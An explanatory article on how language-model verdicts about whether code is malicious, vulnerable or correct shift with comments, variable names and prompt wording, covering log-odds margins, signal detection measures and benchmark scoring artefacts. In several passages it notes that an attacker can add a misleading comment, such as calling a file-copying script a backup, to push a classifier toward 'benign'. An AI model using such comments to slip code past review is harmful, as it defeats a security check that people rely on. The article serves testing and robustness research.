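# Sensitivity of language-model verdicts on code to small changes in prompts and comments, and how to test for it

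## What a small change is when a model judges code

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. Much of that text is source code, so a model that can write a program can also give an opinion on whether one is malicious, has a security hole, or does its job correctly. Companies use such opinions in bulk. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe a system at the software company Datadog that reviews every code change its engineers submit, nearly 10,000 a week, and labels each one benign or malicious.

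The model's verdict on a piece of code, or label, can change even when what the program does stays the same. Adding a comment, renaming a variable or rewording the question can make the model call code benign that it had called malicious, or the reverse. A change of verdict on the same item is called a flip. Only some flips are mistakes, and identifying them requires knowing what the edit changed and what the model was asked.

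### From code to label

To use a language model as a classifier, a developer writes an instruction, such as to say whether the code below is malicious or benign, and sends it with the code. In a chat interface, these look like separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of the company's model library, explains that software converts them into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Control tokens mark where each speaker's part begins. These markers help because the model has been trained to treat the parts differently, but they don't enforce a separation. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". A comment in the code therefore reaches the model as part of the same token sequence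 as the instruction.

A model produces a label by the same process as other text, assigning a probability to every token that could come next, and the developer can limit the answer to a fixed list of labels. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant, which Google's Gemini has to label positive, negative or neutral. The log probabilities are −0.0214 for neutral, −4.8219 for positive and −5.6293 for negative, or about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4% as probabilities. Dong suggests sending an item to a person when the two leading labels have similar scores.

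When there are only two labels, let *s*(*x*) be the probability of "malicious" for an input *x*, and let *t* be a threshold. The system flags *x* when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. An edit that turns *x* into *x*′ flips the verdict when *s*(*x*) and *s*(*x*′) fall on opposite sides of *t*. With *t* at 0.5, an edit that moves the score from 0.95 to 0.80 does not change the verdict, but a smaller move from 0.55 to 0.45 does. Developers who read the probabilities can set *t* themselves, which OpenAI's *Using logprobs* lists among the uses of the feature. Many systems instead take the label the model writes, often after a passage of reasoning that becomes part of the input for generating the label. A single flip may also be chance, since the same input can get different labels when submitted twice. A flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes, therefore means little unless the run-to-run noise is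 also reported.

A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a malicious or vulnerable item that it passes as safe. Lowering *t* catches more of the bad items but raises more false alarms, and the false positive rate people can tolerate depends on the volume of changes. The early prototypes at Datadog had a false positive rate above 10%, which at 10,000 mostly harmless changes a week would mean around a thousand false alarms. Lamb and colleagues report bringing the rate below 0.03%, which would mean at most about three. A flip from malicious to benign creates a false negative if the code is malicious and removes a false positive if it is harmless.

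### What an interpreter ignores

Here is a Python script of ten lines that copies an application's configuration files to a server, whose disk appears as a folder on the local machine:

```python
import shutil
from pathlib import Path

source = Path("/etc/myapp")
target = Path("/mnt/server01/myapp")

target.mkdir(parents=True, exist_ok=True)
for path in source.glob("*.conf"):
    shutil.copy2(path, target / path.name)
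print("done")
```

A second version has the same code plus a neutral comment that restates in English what the code does. A third has a comment that calls the script a nightly backup. Python runs all three identically. The interpreter first splits a program into its own tokens, and the syntax ignores comments, according to *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of Python's official language reference. (An exception is a comment in the first two lines that declares the file's character encoding.) Renaming the variables `source` and `target` to `a` and `b` would not matter either, provided that every occurrence changes. Other words in the script can't be changed so freely. `shutil` and `copy2` belong to Python's standard library, and the paths in quotation marks are data, so changing a path changes which files the script copies or where they go.

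*NatGen* (2022), a paper on training code models, distinguishes two channels of information in source code. Compilers and interpreters use the formal channel, which determines exactly what the program does. People rely on the natural channel, which includes variable names and comments, and a language model takes in both channels at once.

A behaviour-preserving edit changes source code without changing what the program does. How much must stay the same depends on the definition. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, require only that two functions return the same outputs for the same inputs. They sort equivalent pairs into four types taken from research on duplicated code. From the mildest type to the most extreme, the pairs differ in layout and comments, in names, in added or altered statements, or in the algorithm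 used, as when one program sorts a list by mergesort and another by insertion sort.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They change only locally defined names and keep control flow, data flow, operations and literal values fixed. They exclude cases in which a name can affect what happens at run time, such as when a program looks up a variable by its name, and they compare the parsed structure of the two versions to confirm that nothing else changed. This standard is easier to defend because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, and passing the same tests does not prove that they are.

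In vulnerability detection, a small change only has to preserve the label, which is whether the code contains a vulnerability. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) calls a transformation semantic-preserving if it leaves the true label of every snippet in a dataset unchanged, and label-inverting if it changes the label, as when a patch removes the flaw. A sound detector keeps its correct verdict when the label stays the same and changes its verdict when the label changes. Both requirements are necessary, because a detector that called everything safe would never change its verdict. The six detectors that Risse and Böhme trained on standard data did worse than random guessing, on average, at telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

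### Three places where a change can occur

A person can change a model's verdict on code, deliberately or by accident, by altering the question, the natural language inside the code, or the form and amount of the code around the part that matters.

Changes to the question include rewording it, reordering the instructions, and putting solved examples before the item. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022–23, whether a description matched a piece of code. Its accuracy was 69.2% with the instruction alone and 78.3% with two examples added. Some rewordings, however, change the meaning of the question. For example, a model does not contradict itself if it says that the copying script is not malicious but that someone could use it to steal configuration files.

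Comments and names in code can be informative, missing, or misleading. Shen and colleagues tested these conditions by giving the same programs their original names, then numbered placeholders, then names borrowed from an unrelated program. On the matching task, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 88.3% with the original names to 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with borrowed names, where guessing would give 50%. The first drop is what one would expect when useful information is removed. The further drop comes from misleading names, even though the model can see the code that contradicts them.

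Surrounding code includes unused functions, rewritten loops, and the rest of the file. As a control, Shen and colleagues inserted a block of code that did not affect the result, without changing any names. GPT-3.5's score on the matching task fell from 78.3% to 64.0%, while the three other models compared each lost less than one point. Length also matters. Datadog's classifier gave worse verdicts on very large changes, so Lamb and colleagues split these into chunks and classify the whole change as malicious if any chunk is judged malicious.

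The places overlap because a comment is also extra text, so the copying script needs its second version, the one with a neutral comment. If a model's verdict reliably changes between the bare script and that version, the presence of a comment was enough to change it. If the verdict changes only on the third version, the claim about a nightly backup caused the change.

### Judging behaviour and judging intent

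Suppose a model calls the bare script malicious and the nightly-backup version benign. The flip may be reasonable even though the program is the same. One definition of malware in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Intention and authorization are facts about people. The same ten lines that copy configuration files to the company's server are maintenance when an administrator runs them and data theft when an intruder who has taken over that server does. This problem came up early in malware review. *LLM-assisted Malware Review* (Plate, 2023) quotes GPT-3.5 accurately describing how a script sent files from a gaming platform to an outside address, but calling the script not malicious because its impact depended on an intent that the script could not show.

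Honest programmers label their backups, so a comment calling a script a backup makes an innocent explanation more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. With invented figures, if 2 in 100 scripts of this sort are malicious, and the comment appears in half of the harmless ones and a tenth of the malicious ones, then the malicious share among scripts with the comment is 0.2 in 49.2, or about 0.4%, down from 2%. A reviewer who ignored the comment would be discarding evidence. But an attacker can easily type the same comment. Once malicious scripts carry it as often as harmless ones, the share returns to 2% and the comment is no longer evidence either way. A model cannot determine from the text how often malicious scripts carry the comment, or whether this particular comment is true.

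Evidence is more valuable when an attacker cannot simply type it into the file. Lamb and colleagues write that legitimate changes "can look indistinguishable from abuse". Datadog's later design, which Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, has a second stage that examines the author's history, earlier commits and dependencies whenever the first stage finds a change suspicious. On 690 test changes, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86%, or from about 18 errors to one, mainly because false positives fell from 17 to none. The second stage also runs on a stronger model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the outside evidence alone.

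Changing the comment should not, however, change the answer to a question about the script's behaviour. The ten lines of code determine whether the script copies the files ending in `.conf` from one folder to another, and neither comment affects that. If the model's verdict changes with the comment, one of its two answers is wrong.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both kinds of question, using code with obscured names. For intent, models summarised classes written for practical purposes. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but described updates to a grid line by line when it didn't. Its average score for summaries of whole classes, as graded by GPT-4o itself, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Much of that drop is reasonable, since the names held information that the structure did not. For behaviour, models predicted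 a program's exact output, which variable names cannot affect. Most scores still fell. On 96 of the more complex competition programs, replacing names with neutral placeholders lowered GPT-4o's score from 82.9% to 75.5% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 80.2% to 65.3%. DeepSeek V3's score fell only from 99.3% to 98.6% on those programs, but it fell from 90.0% to 69.3% on the more complex practical classes when names were made of look-alike characters.

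Memorization may be part of the cause. When Le and colleagues changed the inputs to these competition programs, Llama 4 Maverick gave the answer for the old input nine times with the original names, five times with obscured names, and three times with misleading names. Familiar names seem to have led the model to recall an answer instead of calculating it.

Shen and colleagues found a smaller effect on an easier question. They chose 317 variables whose type (a number, a piece of text, a list) could be inferred from nearby code, replaced each variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name, and asked three models for the type. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. Names apparently matter less when the answer is in nearby code than when the model has to trace a long execution. All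 the models in these two experiments are well behind current ones, so the sizes of the effects may have changed.

Verdicts on vulnerability and correctness depend mostly, but not entirely, on the code's behaviour. Whether a function is vulnerable can depend on code elsewhere in the program, and a comment may be the only information available about that code. Correctness is always judged against some statement of what the program should do. If the question supplies that statement, a comment in the code should not alter the verdict. If it does not, the comment may be the only specification, and a different comment can rightly change the verdict. For example, the copying script is correct if it is meant to copy `.conf` files and incorrect if it is meant to back up the whole folder.

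## How added text can move a verdict

A comment or a reworded question changes a verdict by moving the label probabilities across the threshold. A shift of the same size can change the verdict on one file but not on another.

### Scores, shifts and margins

Probabilities are a poor scale for comparing such pushes, since they bunch together near 0 and 1. Log-odds spread them out. Let *p* be the probability of "malicious", which leaves 1 − *p* for "benign", and from here on let *s* stand for the log-odds:

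*s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 0 means that the two labels are equally likely, and a positive score favours "malicious". Log-odds also make evidence easy to combine, because multiplying odds, as Bayes' rule does, means adding log-odds. In the earlier example, a backup comment was five times as common in harmless scripts as in malicious ones. A reader who knew this would add ln(1/5), or about −1.6, to the score of every script with the comment, regardless of the script's code.

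An edit to the input works the same way if it adds a shift *d* to the score. The margin is the distance from the score to the threshold, which is the absolute value of *s* when the threshold is *p* = 0.5. The verdict flips when the shift is towards the threshold and larger than the margin.

Suppose a comment shifts the scores of two files by −1.0 each. The first file, at *p* = 0.97, has a score of 3.48, which falls to 2.48, so *p* drops to about 0.92 and the verdict stays malicious. The second, at *p* = 0.60, has a score of only 0.41, which falls to −0.59, so *p* drops to about 0.36 and the verdict flips.

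This comment flips every file whose *p* starts between 0.50 and 0.73. In a collection of 1,000 files, the flip rate is 5% if 50 files are in that range and 20% if 200 are. The same model and comment will therefore produce more flips on a test set full of borderline cases than on ordinary code.

Counting only flips also discards information about the push. *Framing Matters* (2026), a study of how wording affects models' decisions, sorts items by whether the decision changed and whether the probabilities shifted a lot. A shift is large if the changes in the two labels' probabilities add up to 0.3 or more, so the earlier move from 0.55 to 0.45 is a flip with a small shift. A drawback of this measure for comparing edits is that the same push of −1.0 counts as large for the file at 0.60 (a total of 0.49) and small for the file at 0.97 (about 0.10).

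The log-odds scale also makes it easy to compare the three versions of the copying script. Suppose the bare script scores *p* = 0.60, the version with a neutral comment 0.55, and the version with the backup comment 0.36. The presence of a comment then shifts the log-odds by −0.2, and the claim about a backup shifts them by a further −0.8.

### Evidence that flips gather near the threshold

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues dropped apostrophes, removed accents or added typing errors in 4,200 French questions with fixed answer options, changing at most about a tenth of the words. The heavier edits lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points across six models. In all six, correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of questions where the two leading answers had been closest in probability before the edit. On one arithmetic question, Qwen3-14B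 kept the right answer after the lighter edit, though that answer's probability changed, and switched to a wrong one after the heavier edit.

Chance flips are also more common near the threshold. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a language model that judges chatbot answers as wins, ties or losses. When the model was given the same input again, the result changed for 43.4% of items with a margin of zero, but for only 4.3% and 5.5% at the two highest margins. The margins came from a separate run, so chance in the compared runs cannot have created the pattern. A large share of the flips that follow an edit near the threshold might therefore have happened without it.

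Evidence from safety classifiers fits the margin account less well. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four models a more lenient rubric for deciding whether an item was unsafe. Between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, at least 99% of them from unsafe to safe. Verdicts on ambiguous items changed more often than those on clear items, by 3 to 20 percentage points, as the account predicts. But when the rubric was merely rewritten, ambiguity made no such difference. One possible reason is that a model's score for an item with an ambiguous label need not be close to the threshold.

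### How uniform the shift is

The simple picture uses the same shift *d* for every file. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured how realistic that is for a different kind of verdict. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and one added sentence told them what share of the study's texts was AI-written. Raising that share from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, so a reader who believed the sentence would shift every text's score by ln 16, or 2.77.

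Six base models, trained only to continue text, moved by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, and by nearly the same amount for each text. Five of their six post-trained versions, trained further to act as assistants, moved by 3.67 to 10.93, well past the reference value. Their shifts also varied considerably from text to text. A single *d* is therefore a good approximation for the base models but a rough one for the assistants that companies use as classifiers.

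The size of the shift also depended on the sentence's wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it was 10.65 when the sentence named the AI share first and 5.61 when it named the human share first.

These shifts can't be read directly as flip rates, because post-trained models also gave more extreme scores in general, and a shift of a given size flips fewer verdicts when scores lie further apart. The added sentence moved scores by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained ones, measured against the spread of scores among texts of the same class. The difference remains, but it is much smaller than in the raw shifts.

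### Sampling and written reasoning

The calculation above assumes that the system always returns the more probable label. Many systems instead sample the label at random according to its probability. Two identical runs on a file at *p* = 0.60 then give different labels 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If a comment lowers *p* to 0.36, the original and the commented version get different labels 53% of the time. With one pair of runs, it is hard to distinguish such an edit from noise, even though the edit moved the file across the threshold. Sampling also occasionally flips confident verdicts. For the file that went from 0.97 to 0.92, two runs on the original give different labels 6% of the time, and the original and the edited version get different labels 10% of the time.

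When a model writes an explanation before its label, that explanation becomes part of the input for the label. A comment can therefore affect the label by changing which explanation the model starts to write.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model begins half of its explanations of a script by describing a backup and half by describing a transfer of sensitive files. It answers "malicious" 10% of the time after the backup opening and 90% of the time after the other, or 50% overall. If a comment raises the share of backup openings to 90%, the overall figure falls to 18%, even though the rate after each opening is unchanged. The probability of "malicious" at the end of a single run would be 0.1 or 0.9, which would misleadingly make the verdict look stable, when it actually depended on a first sentence that could easily have been different.

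That example follows from how models generate text, but it doesn't show how strongly an early sentence affects a verdict in practice. Laubrock's measurements don't show this either, because the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning.

### Threshold shift and discrimination

If a comment makes a classifier flag fewer malicious files, two quite different things may have happened. The classifier may have become more reluctant to flag anything, which is a threshold shift. Or it may have become worse at telling malicious from harmless code, which is a loss of discrimination. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed for human judgements, separates them with two formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models:

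*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The hit rate *H* is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless files that it flags. The function *z* converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The discrimination measure *d*′ (read "d-prime", unrelated to the shift *d*) is the distance between the two classes' scores in units of their spread. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the classes. A positive *c* means the classifier leans towards not flagging.

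The invented figures below show two ways a comment could lower the same classifier's detection rate to 78%. Accuracy is calculated for equal numbers of malicious and harmless files.

| Situation | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| Threshold shift | 78% | 3.7% | 2.56 | 0.50 | 87% |
| Loss of discrimination | 78% | 22% | 1.54 | 0 | 78% |

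A test that uses only malicious files can't distinguish a shift in the model's threshold from a loss of its ability to tell malicious files from harmless ones. Including harmless files makes it possible to tell which change occurred. A developer can correct a threshold shift by moving the threshold back, but no threshold will restore the lost ability.

In the log-odds model, adding the same *d* to every score produces the threshold shift. The order of the files doesn't change, so *d*′ stays the same and only *c* changes. The figures in the table correspond to a shift of −1.0 when the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 2. About 9% of the verdicts flip, but accuracy falls by less than 3 points because some of the flips remove false alarms. A shift that varies between files can also reorder them, and then *d*′ changes too.

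Real added text mostly behaves like a threshold shift. Laubrock found that raising the stated AI share moved *c* towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, *c* could not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Discrimination changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, though the change was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 comparisons. Merely including a sentence that stated the AI share moved *c* by 0.42 on average. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the corresponding finding for models that refuse unsafe requests.

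A single accuracy figure can also hide differences of this kind between models. On a test of when a model should call an external tool, Dong and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. A prompt change that made both models call the tool more often would therefore help gemma-2-9b and harm Phi-3.5-mini.

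The criterion also reflects habits unrelated to the evidence. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "no" favoured using the tool. For four models, the apparent caution was largely a preference for the word "no". The other twelve stayed cautious under both wordings. A code classifier choosing between "malicious" and "benign" could have a similar preference for one of the words, and reversing the question would help to reveal it.

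The formulas assume that the scores of the two classes are equally spread out, in which case a standard diagnostic plot has a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found slopes of 0.52 to 0.63 for instruction-tuned models on factual questions, so the spreads differed considerably. When the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone can change the *d*′ that the simple formula gives. Cacioli also tested temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random, across 168,000 trials. Temperature changed both discrimination and the criterion, so a developer cannot use it to adjust the threshold alone.

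### What label scores and internal states reveal

The log-odds of two labels measure how likely the model is to write one relative to the other, not whether it is likely to write either. If the labels have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, their log-odds correspond to a 75% to 25% split, even though the model would almost always write something else.

Added text can move a verdict when the prompt is vague. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts, which give the text and the start of a sentence to complete, with instructions that state the task and usually the permitted labels. Under minimal prompts, the label probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹, and instructions often raised them. When probabilities are that low, the verdict depends on differences close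 to noise, which helps to explain why accuracy varied more between wordings when the prompts were minimal.

Prompts with higher label probabilities also tended to give more accurate results. The correlation across prompts was 0.757 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.532 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.337 for Llama 2 13B. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in accuracy associated with label probability, which is 57% for Llama 3.1 8B and only 11% for Llama 2 13B. Label probability here describes a prompt and is averaged over all labels. A developer can use it to spot a badly posed question, but not as a substitute for the margin of a particular file.

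Pecher and colleagues tested whether a vague prompt affects only a model's final choice of words or also the processing that leads up to it. They trained probes, small separate classifiers that try to predict the correct label from the model's internal activity at each layer. On simple sentiment and news tasks, the probes did almost as well with minimal prompts as with instructions. On multiple-choice questions, their accuracy was about 10% lower on average with minimal prompts and varied more from prompt to prompt. The vague wording had therefore affected the internal representations too, mainly on the harder tasks. These probes could detect nonlinear patterns in the activity, while simpler linear probes did worse than chance in the later layers.

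A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may still fail to use it. In Laubrock's experiments, probes separated human from AI texts well in every model, with a median *d*′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper articles. The *d*′ of the models' own answers was often near zero or negative. The post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper articles, which means it generally preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A shift in the threshold for answering "AI" can't cause this, because it doesn't change how the texts rank by that preference.

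Laubrock then swapped internal states between two base models and their fine-tuned versions at selected points in the prompt. From the middle layers onward, swapping the states for the text itself changed the answers almost not at all. Swapping the states for the question and answer cue that followed transferred much or all of the change that fine-tuning had caused. Fine-tuning had apparently left the models' representation of the text much the same but changed how they used it to answer. A model could reach a wrong verdict on code in the same way, by representing the relevant facts but misusing them. However, a probe's success alone supports only limited conclusions, since simple word-frequency counts separated the chat messages even better than the probes did (*d*′ = 1.73).

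### Structure and names as sources of meaning

The facts a model might represent about code come from the program's structure and from its names and comments. These two sources usually agree, so a model trained on ordinary code learns to rely on both, and it is hard to tell from ordinary code which one produced a verdict.

Models can use a program's structure when its names offer little information. Le and colleagues found that models lost much of their ability to summarise practical classes without the original names, but lost far less on programs from coding competitions. GPT-4o's score for the competition summaries fell from 73.4 to 70.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly. Variable names in competition code are typically about two characters long, compared with about eight in the practical classes, so losing them removes less information. Competition programs also often use standard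 algorithms that a model can recognise from their structure.

When names point to a different program, they compete with the structure. Shen and colleagues showed models a piece of code with two descriptions, one of that code and one of the unrelated program from which they had borrowed names. Accuracy at choosing the right description was as follows:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
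|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models lost almost nothing with placeholders, so the structure was enough for the task. The same three lost 20 to 25 points when the names pointed to the other description. In the log-odds model, the borrowed names added a shift towards the wrong answer, which in roughly a quarter of cases exceeded the margin that the structure had provided. The models' written summaries also shifted towards the other program's description, resembling it more than chance would produce, but they remained closer to the correct one.

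Names that are hard to tell apart can lower accuracy more than misleading ones. When Le and colleagues asked for the output of competition programs, all four models did worst with names made of look-alike characters. These names cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.9% to 68.7%, while misleading names cut it only to 82.3%. Look-alike names carry no false meaning but probably make it harder to keep track of which variable is which, so a drop in accuracy after renaming does not by itself prove that the names' meaning misled the model.

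Studies of internal activity suggest that models represent names better than they represent what code does. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Troshin and Chirkova in which probes could recover syntax and properties of names from code models, but had more difficulty detecting whether two programs were equivalent.

A model that relies on names may also fail to react when the code's structure changes. In *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (2024), Nguyen, Vu and colleagues describe a function called `belowZero`, which adds up bank operations and returns true if the balance ever becomes negative. They deleted the check for a negative balance, so the function returned true after the first operation whatever the amount. Microsoft's small model phi-2 still wrote that it returned true if the sum was below zero. An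 analysis found that the function's name was among the words that influenced this summary. In wider tests of four other models, dating from 2023 and 2024, outputs stayed stable under edits that preserved behaviour more reliably than they changed under edits that altered it.

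## Changing the wording or layout of the question

A developer can change the question without changing the file under review, for example by rewording a sentence of the instruction, listing the labels in a different order, or replacing a colon with a dash. These edits add no information about the file, so a reliable classifier would return the same verdict.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only the layout of prompts could change the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 13B by as much as 76 percentage points on some tasks. The study varied the capitalization of field names such as "Question", the punctuation and spacing after them, the gaps between answer options, and the style of the option numbers. For example, one prompt might have "Question:" and options A) and B), while another has "QUESTION-"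 and options 1. and 2. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) varied prompts in the same way.

A gap of 76 points means that accuracy under the worst layout was 24% or less. On a task with two equally common labels, random guessing gives 50%, so a score that low means that either the layout biased the model towards the wrong label or the scoring failed to recognise correct answers.

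### Answers that the scoring misses

Most benchmarks score answers automatically. One method searches the model's text for a pattern, such as a single digit. Another compares the probabilities of the permitted options without letting the model write an answer. Both can fail when the model would naturally phrase its answer differently. If a template numbers the options 1 to 4 and the model writes out the text of the correct option instead of its number, a search for a digit marks the answer wrong.

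Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors account for much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates varied the wording of the instruction, the numbering of the options and the way of asking for a response, but kept the content of the questions. They compared automatic scoring with scoring by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

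Rankings of models also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between rankings from different templates, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Benchmark | Automatic scoring, four models | Judging model, same four | Judging model, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Only the first two columns of figures can be compared fairly, because automatic scoring covered only the four open models. The last column adds three commercial models, and including much stronger models makes a ranking more consistent across templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ranking of the four open models still depended heavily on the template.

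Fixed scoring rules can do as well as a judging model if they recognise equivalent answers. On a mathematics benchmark where the rules simplified expressions before comparing them, the correlation was 0.96 with either the rules or the judging model.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model answered 27% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The flip rate between any two templates is lower because there are fewer chances for a change. It averages between 4.5% and 15%, depending on how evenly the right and wrong answers were split. These flips matter when deciding whether to block a particular code change, even if they cancel out in a comparison of models.

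Seleznyov and colleagues found that comparing option probabilities gave steadier results than letting the model write its answer in all eight of the small open models they tested, which the scoring explanation does not predict. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts was about 1.5 points with option probabilities and 16 with written answers. Part of the difference may again be due to scoring, since a written answer had to match the expected one exactly after some clean-up. The prompts also contained two solved examples in the same layout as the question, which may have made the option probabilities more reliable.

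A code classifier can avoid most of this problem by restricting the model's output to a fixed list of labels. Without that limit, an answer the software can't read is a real failure, not just a measurement error. For example, if the software treats a missing label as benign, a malicious file can pass even though the model described it correctly.

### Instructions that leave the task unclear

Another explanation is that many studies used prompts that barely stated the task. Pecher and colleagues compared minimal prompts with instructions and also measured how much accuracy improved with better prompts. They used ten prompts of each kind, seven datasets, and five small models, each in base and instruction-tuned versions.

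On multiple-choice questions, results varied by 20 to 30% across minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3% across instructions. Instructions raised average accuracy by only about 3%, so their main benefit was stability. But on AG News, where the model sorts news stories by topic, every model was less accurate with instructions than with minimal prompts. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B also did worse with instructions on sentiment and emotion tasks. These failures occurred mostly in base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions.

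Two solved examples per label gave the most consistent improvement for both kinds of prompt. Calibration, which corrects a model's bias toward certain labels by checking what it outputs when the input is empty, did nearly as well. Its accuracy ranged from 8 points lower than with examples to 1.5 points higher. Using both added little, which suggests that they correct the same problem.

Pecher and colleagues rewrote whole prompts, so their results don't show the effect of changing a single word in a good instruction. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) come closer to testing this in *Much Ado about Prompting*, using newer models and much longer prompts. They took three codebooks that economists had written for human annotators. One defines when a player's message in a game counts as a promise, and the other two explain how to judge how many steps ahead a player is reasoning. The short prompts described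 the categories in a line, while the full ones reproduced the codebook at up to 1,500 words.

For GPT 5.4, the full codebook raised agreement with human annotators from 47.4% to 81.3% on one reasoning task and from 49.6% to 81.0% on the other. It made almost no difference on promises (73.2% and 74.2%), presumably because the model could already recognize them. Adding the codebook's solved examples raised agreement on promises to 88.2%.

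Çelebi and Penczynski next changed the layout of the prompt, for instance from headings and bullet points to plain prose. They also added or removed two framing sentences, one naming the kind of experiment and one giving the model a role, such as behavioural economist. The table gives the number of comparisons, across four models and three tasks, in which accuracy changed significantly.

| Change | Short prompt | Full codebook |
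|---|---|---|
| Layout | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Framing sentences | 18 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

Under the short prompt, the same change often helped one model and harmed another. Under the full codebook, four framing effects remained. Three were gains of 2.8 to 3.6 points for GPT 5.4, and all three came from the sentence naming the experiment, which arguably adds information. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point in every model when the prompt had no solved examples.

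Letting the model reason before answering did not make up for a poor prompt. On one reasoning task, it lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points with the short prompt and made no significant difference with the full codebook.

These results support the claim that unclear prompts cause much of the sensitivity, but they are weaker evidence about individual verdicts. The statistical test checks whether changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right, so if 60 of 1,000 items change in each direction, it finds no effect even though 12% of verdicts flipped. Some of those flips would be chance, since Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8 to 12% of classifications changed over 30 to 50 runs of the same prompt. They also used only items on which two human annotators had agreed, which probably removed many of the borderline cases where flips are most likely.

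Neither experiment involved code, but "malicious" is closer to the economists' reasoning levels than to an everyday word like "promise". A fuller prompt could specify whether to judge a script's behaviour or its author's intent, and whether to assume that the author had permission.

### Reducing the effect of layout

Seleznyov and colleagues also compared methods for making models less sensitive. On 52 tasks, they measured the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten layouts. Their baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples.

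The most effective method was batch calibration, which averages the log probability of each label over a batch of items and subtracts that average from each item's score. It reduced the spread significantly in six of eight models and raised accuracy in all eight. Averaging label probabilities over several layouts reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout can distort the average. Fine-tuning on examples in varied layouts improved accuracy the most but reduced the spread in only one model.

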